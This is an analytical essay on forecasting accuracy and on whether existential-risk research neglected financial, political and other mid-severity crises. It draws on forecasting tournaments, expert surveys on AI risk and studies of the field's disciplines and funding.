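Defense One's *What US Intelligence Thought 2020 Would Look Like* (2020) reviews the 2004 edition in detail. The analysts did better on populism than anybody writing about existential risk at the time. They expected "charismatic, self-styled populist leaders" to become a potent political force by exploiting anger about inequality, though mainly in Latin America and Asia rather than in Britain or the United States. They were badly wrong about Russia, which annexed Crimea ten years later. They thought ill health and a shrinking population would limit its power, and wrote that the prospect of Moscow regaining control over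 former Soviet states "seems improbable".

Such a report is hard to score because parts of it are fiction. In one scenario, a young preacher founds a new caliphate that wins followers online. In another, China and Taiwan fight over Taiwanese independence. Defense One counts the caliphate as partly right, since Islamic State declared one in 2014, and the Taiwan clash as wrong, but the analysts weren't predicting either event. Anyone who writes enough scenarios will eventually write one that resembles a real event, so a reader who remembers only the caliphate will think better of the report than it deserves.

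According to *Mission Integration*, a page by ODNI, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, the aim of the series is to help people prepare for an array of possible futures, not to give a specific prediction. Critics have still complained that it lacks imagination. The political scientist Michael Horowitz told The Washington Times (2012) that analysts in the 1990s could see the threat from groups like al-Qaeda growing, but couldn't imagine anything like the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Towards a More Contested World?* (Delcroix, 2021) reviews the series and stresses how conventional it is.

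The lists show that a group with a broad remit could easily identify possible economic and political troubles years in advance. They are much weaker evidence that such a group could predict which of them would happen.

### How to score a forecast

Tournaments and online platforms ask for probabilities on questions with a clear answer, so they can grade people afterwards. The usual grade is the *Brier score*. For an event that either happens or doesn't, it is

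(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect and 1 is as bad as possible. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. (Some platforms add the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every score.)

Suppose three people forecast four events, and three of the four happen. The first says 75 per cent each time and scores

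(3 × 0.25² + 0.75²) / 4 ≈ 0.19.

The second says 50 per cent each time and scores 0.25. The third is certain of all four and also scores 0.25, because one confident mistake adds a full point before averaging. The first forecaster does better by expressing the right amount of doubt, despite looking foolish about the fourth event.

The World Economic Forum's warning does badly on this test. In the survey Bostrom and Cirkovic cited, respondents ranked a collapse in asset prices near the top of their list of risks but gave it only a 10 to 20 per cent chance of happening within ten years. Because the collapse did happen, that forecast gets a Brier score between 0.64 and 0.81, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

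### Brexit and the 2016 election

The public platform Good Judgment Open grew out of a research project that had won a forecasting tournament run by American intelligence. On its question *Will a majority of voters in Britain's upcoming referendum elect to remain* (2016), 1,740 people forecast the vote on European Union membership. Their final forecast gave Remain a 75 per cent chance. Leave won, so the forecast's squared error was 0.56, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Superforecasters, the people with the best records, gave Leave only a 23 per cent chance.

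Forecasts of the American election failed in about the same way. Good Authority's *Which election forecast was the most accurate?* (2016) compares five sets of forecasts and finds that all of them scored above 0.50, more than twice as bad as a coin toss. Good Judgment had the best score, 0.56, followed by the prediction market Hypermind at 0.61. Those scores imply that Good Judgment gave Hillary Clinton about a 75 per cent chance of winning and Hypermind about 78 per cent. CNN's prediction market, an online game, had her at 91 per cent the day before the vote, according to Comic Sands' *CNN Political Prediction Markets Weigh in on Election Day* (2016).

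A blog post by the asset manager Russell Investments, *What if the experts were right to put Trump’s and Brexit’s chances* (2016), raises the possibility that these forecasts were unlucky rather than bad. It takes both chances to be roughly 30 per cent. If each event had a one in four chance and they were independent, both would happen one time in 16, which is unlucky but not extraordinary. But they weren't independent. If a common mood among voters lay behind both, Brexit was evidence about Trump's chances, and forecasters had more than four months to use it.

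The political scientist John Sides reported on Good Judgment Open that, by early November, the 215 forecasters who had earlier thought Brexit at least somewhat likely gave Trump a 30 per cent chance of winning. Those who had thought Brexit unlikely gave him 15 per cent, so even the more accurate group on Brexit expected him to lose. Good Authority suggests that forecasters should have looked at populists' successes abroad, including Orbán's, instead of concentrating on the latest polls, though it acknowledges that the right comparisons are easier to pick in hindsight.

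These results somewhat weaken the charge against existential-risk researchers, because practised forecasters with every incentive to get these two votes right thought the wrong outcome more likely in both. But a one in four chance was still too high to ignore. Anyone who cared how populist governments might affect arms control or pandemic planning had enough reason to start work in the spring of 2016.

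### The invasion of Ukraine

The forecasting platforms did well on Ukraine, at least as the invasion of 24 February 2022 approached. Metaculus, one of the largest, gives the history of its users' forecast that Russia would invade that year in *Ukraine Conflict* (2022).

| Date | Days before | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2021 | 74 | 35% | 0.42 |
| 18 January 2022 | 37 | 52% | 0.23 |
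| 12 February | 12 | 65% | 0.12 |
| 19 February | 5 | 75% | 0.06 |
| 22 February | 2 | 89% | 0.01 |

The forecasters did better than a coin flip only from about mid-January. At that point their forecasts were close to the answers international-relations scholars gave in a poll that winter, though the poll's question was easier to satisfy.

Other platforms were slower. Manifold, which uses play money, had the chance of invasion at 36 per cent on 14 February, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Ukraine Warcasting*. The post also finds that Metaculus did better than Good Judgment's superforecasters, though the sites asked slightly different questions. Giving more weight to Metaculus users with better records didn't help. About a week before the invasion, the site's official prediction, which is weighted this way, was 65 per cent, while the typical user's was 79 per cent, according to *900 forecasters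 on whether Russia will invade Ukraine* (2022).

The same crowds then misjudged how the war would go. On its first day, Metaculus users put the chance of Kyiv falling by April as high as 90 per cent. Their estimate was 69 per cent on 28 February and 14 per cent by mid-March, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022). Russia never took the city. The intelligence services made the same mistake, and CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine War* says leading experts' judgments of the two armies were "wildly at variance with reality". So forecasters could interpret a troop build-up that governments were describing every day, but they knew little about how Ukrainians would fight.

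### AI benchmarks

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for a forecasting contest on Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four tests by 30 June of each of the next four years. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt 2022) reported the first results. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best system in 2021 got 6.9 per cent right. Forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by June 2022, but the best system reached 50.3 per cent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that runs from school to postgraduate level, they expected 57.1 per cent and the best system reached about 68 per cent. Forecasters had given scores this high on either test a very low probability.

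The forecasts also underestimated progress on a video test, but overestimated it on the fourth test, which measures robustness, or how well image classifiers withstand deliberate attempts to fool them.

The size of the forecasters' error on MATH depended partly on timing. The system that scored 50.3 per cent came out on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7 per cent, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. One date is therefore not much to judge them by, but they also underestimated later progress. They had expected 52 per cent for June 2025, and by early that year a leading model had scored 97.3 per cent on a 500-problem subset.

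Hypermind's software also stopped forecasters from entering very wide ranges, so some may have been less sure than their forecasts suggested. To check this, Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, the group that later estimated the nuclear risk to London, about $2,500 for a separate forecast without that restriction. The score reached in 2022 was around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

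Steinhardt at first thought the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse, but he changed his mind a year later. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) ranks Metaculus and Steinhardt himself first, then AI experts, then superforecasters, then Hypermind. His earlier impression had come from hallway conversations, and he suspects experts do better when they have to write down numbers and have something at stake.

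### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most direct comparison between specialists and general forecasters ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, some superforecasters and the rest specialists in AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate or existential risk generally. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants forecast alone, then in teams of their own kind, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. Because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, the organisers rewarded participants on extinction questions for predicting what the others would say.

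These are median answers for the period to 2100. A catastrophe here means that at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Any catastrophe | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Human extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction from AI | 0.4% | 3% |

The experts were far more worried than the superforecasters, most of all about AI. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, while the experts thought the opposite. Both groups put the chance of extinction well below the 19 per cent that people at the Oxford conference gave in 2008.

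Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion hardly moved either side, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. In a follow-up in April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Their estimates of the risk this century didn't converge either. But their estimates of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at about 40 per cent for the worried group and 30 per cent for the sceptics, so much of the disagreement was about how soon it might happen.

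By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) found that superforecasters and experts had been almost equally accurate, and both much more accurate than educated members of the public. Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat either of two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everybody's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

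On AI both groups were too cautious, and superforecasters more so. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

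The four results clearly weren't independent, since one burst of progress in language models would raise all four. Multiplying their ratios, which gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view, therefore overstates the evidence. Together, the results probably favour that view by little more than a single ratio of between 2 and 4 to 1.

Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by a factor of 60, compared with 32 for superforecasters. Perhaps experts expect more from any technology they study, and AI happened to be one that advanced quickly. Still, people who followed AI closely forecast it better, which counts against the claim that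 paying attention wouldn't have helped.

Correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. Neither the superforecasters' good records nor the field's experts' better forecasts on AI benchmarks can therefore prove whether the field exaggerates the risk of extinction.

Forecasters may have improved since. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares survey forecasts with that year's benchmark results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, forecasters were 20 points too low.

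### Questions that nobody asked

Forecasting tournaments cover only the questions someone asks, and most of those run for a year or two. The intelligence tournament that made superforecasters famous began in 2011 and Metaculus opened in 2015, so neither has a record on the financial crisis or on the early years of social media and democratic backsliding. Someone who suspected in 2010 that Hungary's courts would lose their independence over the next decade had no platform to record and score that forecast.

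Even for Ukraine, some forecasting questions opened late. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021) opened on 10 December, a week after *The Washington Post* had published the American assessment of Russia's plans. Good Judgment Open's *Between 30 December 2021 and 31 May 2022, will NATO* (2021) opened almost three weeks later. Users proposed both questions, presumably after reading the news.

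A Brier score measures how accurately people answer the questions they are given. The platforms' scores therefore add little to the argument about existential-risk researchers, whom critics mainly fault for not asking about banks, social media feeds and courts. The Persuasion Tournament has the same limitation, since its organisers built it around AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, which the field already studied.

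## Whether a focus on extinction hides smaller disruptions

Critics of the field's focus on extinction claim both that it leads researchers to overlook mid-severity disruptions, such as financial crises, and that these disruptions change existential risk. Either claim could be true without the other. If banking crises don't change existential risk, the field loses nothing by its own standards when it overlooks them. If they do, researchers may still have overlooked them for another reason, such as having few economists in the field.

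### Ord's risk factors

Ord's idea of a risk factor puts the claim about importance in a precise form. Let X be an existential catastrophe this century, and let *f* be the level of some condition, such as hostility between great powers. In *The Precipice*, Ord measures what the condition now contributes to existential risk as

P(X | *f* at its present level) − P(X | *f* at its lowest level).

He also asks how much the risk would grow if the condition went from its present level to its worst.

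Some invented numbers show why this could matter. Suppose that four dangers have chances of 8, 4, 2 and 1 per cent of causing an existential catastrophe this century. If they are independent, the total risk is

1 − (0.92 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.99) ≈ 14.3 per cent.

If a long breakdown in cooperation between governments made each danger a twentieth more likely, the chances would become 8.4, 4.2, 2.1 and 1.05 per cent, and the total would rise by 0.68 percentage points. A fifth danger with a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone would add only 0.09 points. The breakdown would therefore add about eight times as much risk as the fifth danger, even though it couldn't kill everyone by itself.

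The answer depends almost entirely on how much the condition changes the other dangers:

| Change in each of the four dangers | Change in total risk (percentage points) | Compared with the fifth danger |
|---|---|---|
| 5% more likely | +0.68 | About 8 times as large |
| 1% more likely | +0.14 | About 1.6 times as large |
| 0.5% more likely | +0.07 | Slightly smaller |
| 1% less likely | −0.14 | Total risk falls |

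The two are equal, at about 0.6 per cent. Nobody can say whether a financial crisis makes a catastrophe from AI 5 per cent more likely, half a per cent more likely, or less likely because investors stop paying for bigger models. Even Ord's figure for great-power war is a judgment. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) applies his idea to the harm that existing AI systems do to politics and society. It proposes ways this harm could magnify other existential risks, and leaves estimates of their likelihood to later work.

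Contributions measured this way also overlap. If a catastrophe requires both a dangerous technology and hostile governments, removing either would prevent it, so each contributes 100 per cent of the risk. A large contribution therefore doesn't show that a condition deserves priority. If the same grant could cut either the fifth danger by a tenth or the breakdown in cooperation by a thousandth, spending it on the fifth danger would reduce existential risk about 13 times as much.

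### Four models of slower collapse

Ord treats an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event", so in his scheme, smaller disruptions matter when they make such an event more likely. Other researchers argue that smaller disruptions could combine to cause a lasting collapse without any single decisive event.

Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas, who approached the subject from law and policy, presented *Governing Boring Apocalypses* at a Cambridge conference in 2016. They use concepts from disaster research to treat existential risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure. Because these factors are multiplied, halving a vulnerability reduces the risk as much as halving a hazard, and a small hazard can do great damage in a fragile society.

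Liu, Lauta and Maas sort vulnerabilities by origin. Some are unavoidable, such as the human need for food and air. Others arise because people fail to build a defence, such as a system to deflect asteroids, or build something carelessly. Governments create some on purpose. The United States, for example, keeps nuclear missiles ready to launch on a warning from fallible sensors, partly because weapons with no chance of being launched wouldn't deter anybody. Liu, Lauta and Maas also mention failure to coordinate against recurring global economic meltdowns, so finance does appear in the field's literature, though years after Lehman Brothers failed in 2008.

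One path to collapse starts with the world's dependence on a few staple crops. A crop disease cuts the harvest, exporting countries ban exports, and governments fall in countries that import their food. A pandemic then arrives when few states can contain it. The potato blight of the 1840s supports the early steps. It killed about a million people in Ireland, where the poor ate little else, and perhaps a tenth as many in the rest of Europe. The same hazard did far more harm in the more vulnerable country, but the damage didn't spread far enough to bring down civilisation. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* also concedes that the field hasn't been looking in the wrong places, and that a robust society would be little help against the most extreme hazards, such as a physics experiment that made the Earth uninhabitable.

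The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a similar argument about AI. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a *decisive* hypothesis, in which superintelligent AI causes one abrupt catastrophe, with an *accumulative* one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from. For example, fake content could lead people to distrust the news while hackers with AI tools attack banks and hospitals. Governments might respond with mass surveillance and lose more trust. A long blackout, which a healthy society would get through, could then start panics that nobody has the authority to stop. There is good evidence for several of these harms separately, but much less that they combine to weaken society in this way. They may partly cancel out, since a bank that is attacked often will usually improve its defences.

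In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose power without a triggering event. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work and consent. If companies replaced their staff with AI one department at a time, governments could come to depend on taxes from AI companies, and strikes could lose their force. Citizens might still vote, but they would have little left to withhold from a government that ignored the result. This could happen without any AI rebelling, and people might never regain enough power to reverse it. Oil states offer some support for this argument, because governments that can live on oil revenue have tended to be less democratic. But Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has remained one, so strong institutions may be able to resist the effect.

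Polycrisis research covers all kinds of global systems. Michael Lawrence, Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024) use the term *global polycrisis* for crises in several global systems that become causally entangled and significantly harm humanity's prospects. Slow stresses, such as debt, make a system fragile, and a sudden event pushes it into crisis. The crisis spreads because other systems share the same stresses or depend on the one that failed.

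In Sri Lanka, tax cuts and debt had weakened the government's finances before the pandemic stopped tourism. A ban on chemical fertiliser then reduced harvests, and the war in Ukraine raised fuel prices. The country defaulted in 2022, and protesters drove out the president. The IMF lent money the following year, and voters peacefully elected a new president in 2024. The case is good evidence that crises spread as polycrisis researchers describe, but not that they last. A lasting global collapse would require similar crises in so many countries at once that none could rescue the others.

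Elections provide the best evidence that financial crises in particular matter. Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch (2016) studied more than 800 elections in 20 advanced economies since 1870. After a financial crisis, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30 per cent on average, so a party with 10 per cent would get 13. Ordinary recessions had no such effect, and most of the political upheaval had faded after ten years.

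Germany's experience was much worse than average. The Nazis' vote rose from under 3 per cent in 1928 to 37 per cent in July 1932, during the Depression. Hitler's government then started the war in which the United States built the atomic bomb. This is a plausible complete path from an economic slump to higher existential risk. It fits Ord's idea of a risk factor better than it fits any model of slow collapse, because civilisation never collapsed. But it is a single case, and most countries that suffered in the Depression didn't elect fascists.

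### Replies to the models

Societies have recovered many times from shocks far larger than a financial crisis. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, yet Europe kept its main institutions and most of its knowledge. West Germany and Japan passed their pre-war output within about ten years of their defeat in 1945. *What could go wrong?*, a blog post that surveys lists of catastrophes, describes a 2025 review by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks human extinction would be hard to cause because most disasters leave some habitable refuge. But he worries about cascading failures in power and food supplies that would leave survivors less able to withstand the next disaster.

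Recovery is a serious problem for models of slow collapse, which assume that damage arrives faster than societies repair it. A hypothetical society might start with 100 points of resilience, lose 10 in each shock and regain 3 a year. With a shock every five years, it recovers fully before the next one. With a shock every two years, it loses 4 points per cycle and is down to half after 25 years. No existing measure of resilience shows which case the world is in.

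Recovery has sometimes been very slow. Rome didn't regain its ancient population of about a million until the twentieth century. Past societies could get help and ideas from neighbours that were still intact, and a worldwide collapse would leave fewer of those. Modern societies, however, have much more scientific knowledge to rebuild with. The historical record is therefore strong evidence that civilisation would survive one mid-severity disruption, but weaker evidence that it would survive many in a closely connected world.

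Cascade models are also hard to refute, because almost any event can start a story that ends in collapse if the story has enough steps. If a path has five steps and each has a 50 per cent chance of following from the last, the first event leads to collapse about 3 per cent of the time. If each step has a 20 per cent chance, that falls to about 0.03 per cent, and both sets of guesses sound reasonable. Kasirzadeh lists ways of setting the threshold beyond which society becomes too fragile, but leaves evaluating thresholds to other work. Without a threshold, every year in which nothing collapses is consistent with the accumulative hypothesis.

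The decisive hypothesis is similarly hard to disprove, since a superintelligence that hasn't appeared yet may appear later. Researchers could at least check some predictions from models of gradual risk along the way. For example, if resilience is falling, countries should take longer to recover from shocks of similar size than they did a generation ago.

A more practical worry is that a field that studies everything loses its purpose. In *What could go wrong?* (2024), Tähtinen and colleagues collected 153 possible crises for society from 1,714 documents and 54 interviews. A small field could not study them all, but it could review a long list and choose a short one from it. For a 2023 United Nations report, Stauffer and colleagues surveyed experts on 302 hazards and picked out ten that might escalate into a global catastrophe. Their ten include international armed conflict and the disruption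 of infrastructure, but not a financial crisis.

### How experts rank the risks from AI

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries, who rated AI's dramatic and everyday risks on the same scale. The survey ran from September to November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then change their answers. For each of 24 risks, the experts who knew the subject divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming no new AI-specific precautions and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

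These five risks had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

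Political and social risks scored about as high as the dramatic ones. Even with precautions, the chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment, and from environmental harm, also stayed above 10 per cent, while the chance from AI that pursues its own goals fell to 9 per cent. Saeri and colleagues draw on an argument by Kulveit and his co-authors to explain why the centralisation of power would be so hard to prevent.

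However, an outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable harm to rights or democracy. The 2008 crisis cost the United States alone at least 60 times that sum. An expert who gave unemployment a high chance of causing a catastrophe may have been thinking of a bad recession, which Bostrom would have called a ripple. The results show that AI experts take mid-severity harm seriously, but not whether such harm leads to anything worse. Saeri and colleagues note that tournament forecasts for AI disasters with a threshold of 800 million deaths are far lower, at 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030.

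The experts' median estimates of expected harm clustered around the middle level, "substantial", but they differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe. The disagreement was wider for risks with no historical precedent, such as misaligned AI, dangerous capabilities, the centralisation of power and the welfare of AI systems. The amount of disagreement therefore doesn't track whether a risk involves extinction or ordinary politics. People who choose to answer such surveys may also worry more than other experts.

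### Whether worry about extinction crowds out other concerns

The most direct test of the claim about attention comes from the dispute over AI. Since 2023, many critics have said that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

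They showed some participants five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, and others five headlines about its present harms or its benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the groups would differ in what they read about and not in tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter. These are the effects of the extinction headlines on ratings of AI's *present* harms, compared with the control group:

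| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | +0.18 in the first | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 in the second | +0.07 |
| Impact (1–10) | −0.42 in the second | +0.11 |

Only the drop in impact fits the distraction claim. It just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it didn't recur in the third experiment, which had more participants. The only clearly significant result in the table is the first experiment's rise in capability, which goes against the claim. The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Participants still thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

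This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make the public care less about bias or misinformation, at least for a few minutes. But a person can rate two dangers highly without giving anything up, whereas a researcher who spends a year on one can't spend that year on the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

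Research on the COVID-19 pandemic suggests that the difference between worry and attention is important. Psychologists have proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that a new fear displaces old ones. Berazneva, Graeber and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Bandwidth and Environmental Concerns in the Time of COVID*, compared Germans' answers to a long-running survey just before and just after Chancellor Angela Merkel's televised address on the pandemic on 18 March 2020. Concern about the environment didn't fall, and may have risen. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2020), in *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, also found that worry about climate change and terrorism didn't fall as worry about COVID-19 grew, but attention to both subjects did. Critics say existential-risk researchers didn't look at banks and courts, so the finding about attention is more relevant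 to them than the finding about worry.

Governments varied in how much they focused on extreme dangers from AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came after months of publicity about extinction, but it covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as more extreme dangers. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk were about catastrophic or existential dangers and one was about threats to society. The organisers said that other international bodies were already working on everyday harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into its premises and questions several of them. One premise is that talk of extinction drew hype and investment to AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry about extinction.

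Talk of extinction may not even win much public attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that it has failed to produce lasting public pressure for regulation, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people, but their study is about mobilising the public, so it doesn't show whether one fear displaces another.

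The best available evidence about the field itself is what its publications cover. According to *What could go wrong?*, Sepasspour (2023) reviewed 31 books and seven reports on global catastrophic risk and found that eight dangers came up most often: AI, biotechnology, climate change, ecological collapse, near-Earth objects, nuclear weapons, pandemics and supervolcanoes. None is a political or economic crisis. In Tähtinen and colleagues' broader collection, 57 of the 153 crises (about 37 per cent) were political or economic. This confirms that the field's attention is narrow, but it does not show that an interest in extinction is the cause. Richard Posner did not share the field's ethics, yet he chose a similar list in 2004.

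Researchers can name smaller disruptions when asked. In a 2024 exercise, Dal Prá and colleagues asked 32 scientists for global threats that were getting too little attention. The scientists submitted 96 and voted for the 15 they thought most important. The 15 included governments too indebted and distrusted to cope with disasters, a declining ability to agree on facts, the collapse of trade networks and the spread of surveillance states, but no financial crisis.

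## Whether the field's disciplines explain what it missed

Critics often say that philosophers lead existential-risk studies, and that people trained in economics, history or political science would have noticed trouble in banks and elections sooner.

### Who does the work

Neither the Oxford institute nor the Cambridge centre seems to have published a count of its staff by discipline. The table lists prominent people whose training is well known, so it is only a rough guide.

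| Date | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Nick Bostrom (philosophy, physics, computational neuroscience), Anders Sandberg (computational neuroscience), Rafaela Hillerbrand (physics, philosophy), Rebecca Roache (philosophy) | Not yet founded |
| About 2013 | Toby Ord (computer science, philosophy), Eric Drexler (engineering), Stuart Armstrong (mathematics), Daniel Dewey (computer science), Carl Frey (economics) | Founders: Huw Price (philosophy), Martin Rees (astronomy), Jaan Tallinn (physics, software) |
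| About 2018 | Allan Dafoe and Baobao Zhang (political science), Gregory Lewis and Cassidy Nelson (medicine), Owen Cotton-Barratt (mathematics) | Shahar Avin (philosophy of science), Bonnie Wintle (ecology), Julius Weitzdörfer (law), Luke Kemp (international relations) |

Sandberg names economics among the Oxford institute's founding disciplines, along with philosophy, computer science and mathematics. From 2018 the institute also paid for doctoral students in subjects such as law, engineering, medicine and zoology. The Cambridge centre appointed a historian, Matthew Connelly, as its director in 2023. Smaller organizations have weaker ties to philosophy. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute trained in geography, and David Denkenberger, who co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), is an engineer.

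Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) provide the best data on the field's output in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. They searched an open database of academic work and found 3,437 documents that used the terms "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". They grouped documents that cite the same sources, discarded groups that used the terms in some other sense, and reviewed the remaining 1,105 documents. Output grew from about ten documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023.

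The review has ten subject clusters: foundations, AI, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security and resilience, risk management, reasoning about risk, and biotechnology. AI accounts for about a quarter of each year's publications, with climate change close behind. Authors in the United States and Britain produce around 60 per cent of the work, and about three quarters of authors are men. Jehn and colleagues describe the early literature as a narrow set of more philosophical discussions that gradually branched out.

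The review covers subjects and countries but not what the authors studied at university. It also leaves out most forum posts and much technical research on AI, which rarely appear in journals.

"Philosophy-led" therefore describes the field's ideas fairly well but its workforce poorly. Bostrom's 2002 paper and Ord's book, both by philosophers, are among the field's most prominent works, and Bostrom ran the Oxford institute throughout its existence. But Baum and Denkenberger have the most publications in the review. The field has had plenty of mathematicians, computer scientists and natural scientists, but it lacked social scientists, at least in Oxford before 2017.

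### How training and recruitment could narrow attention

One proposed explanation is that the field's favourite methods suit abstract arguments better than historical cases. Sandberg describes a technique that the Oxford institute championed, which uses rough calculations to find factors that are many orders of magnitude larger than others, so that the conclusion holds even when the numbers are very uncertain. If one danger seems a million times as important as another, an error by a factor of a thousand doesn't change which one ranks higher.

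The technique works only when researchers know the direction of each factor's effect. For a banking crisis they don't, and they can't learn it by calculating how large the future could be. They would have to study in detail how past crises affected governments and alliances. Researchers who are used to settling questions by orders of magnitude may never do that study.

But the institute did study cases when it thought a subject important enough. David Manheim and Gregory Lewis compiled a record of people's accidental and deliberate exposures to dangerous pathogens between 1975 and 2016. Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe wrote a history of the Baruch Plan, a failed 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The researchers evidently could do this kind of work, so their methods don't explain why they didn't study banks this way.

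Recruitment through a single social network is a more promising explanation. According to Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Bostrom, Sandberg, Drexler and Yudkowsky all belonged to the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists from the 1990s. Bostrom told Ough that he looked for recruits with brainpower, wide-ranging interests and a willingness to work where there was no clear method yet. These criteria favour no particular discipline, but they may have favoured people who already found the institute's questions the most interesting.

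Short contracts could have strengthened this effect. Sandberg estimates that the institute offered to extend the contracts of only about 30 per cent of the people it hired, and says this selected for those who truly loved its kind of intellectual work. Suppose that half of all new researchers thought ordinary politics important, and that the institute kept 20 per cent of them and 40 per cent of the rest. The overall rate would be 30 per cent, but the politically minded would make up only a third of those who stayed. After a second round at the same rates, they would be down to a fifth. (These retention rates are invented, and there is no evidence that the institute turned anyone away for caring about politics.)

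The university also limited whom the institute could hire. Sandberg writes that senior appointments of people whose home discipline was not philosophy were "nearly impossible to arrange". The institute therefore relied on philosophers partly out of necessity, although it hired junior staff from other disciplines.

Cremer and Kemp stress dependence on a few donors as the mechanism, and the Oxford institute did have few. Between 2005 and 2016 it got about 60 per cent of its money from the Oxford Martin School, which James Martin's gift had created. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018.

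Yet the Martin School is unlikely to have taught researchers to ignore finance. Its director from 2006 to 2016, Ian Goldin, was an economist and former vice-president of the World Bank. He co-wrote *The Butterfly Defect* (2014), in which the 2008 crisis is a leading example of how globalisation spreads risk. Sandberg explains that the school expected the institute to look for long-term, overarching issues and left more specific topics to its other institutes. This looks more like a division of labour than pressure to keep quiet. The institute's one large project on financial firms also began because a company offered to pay for it.

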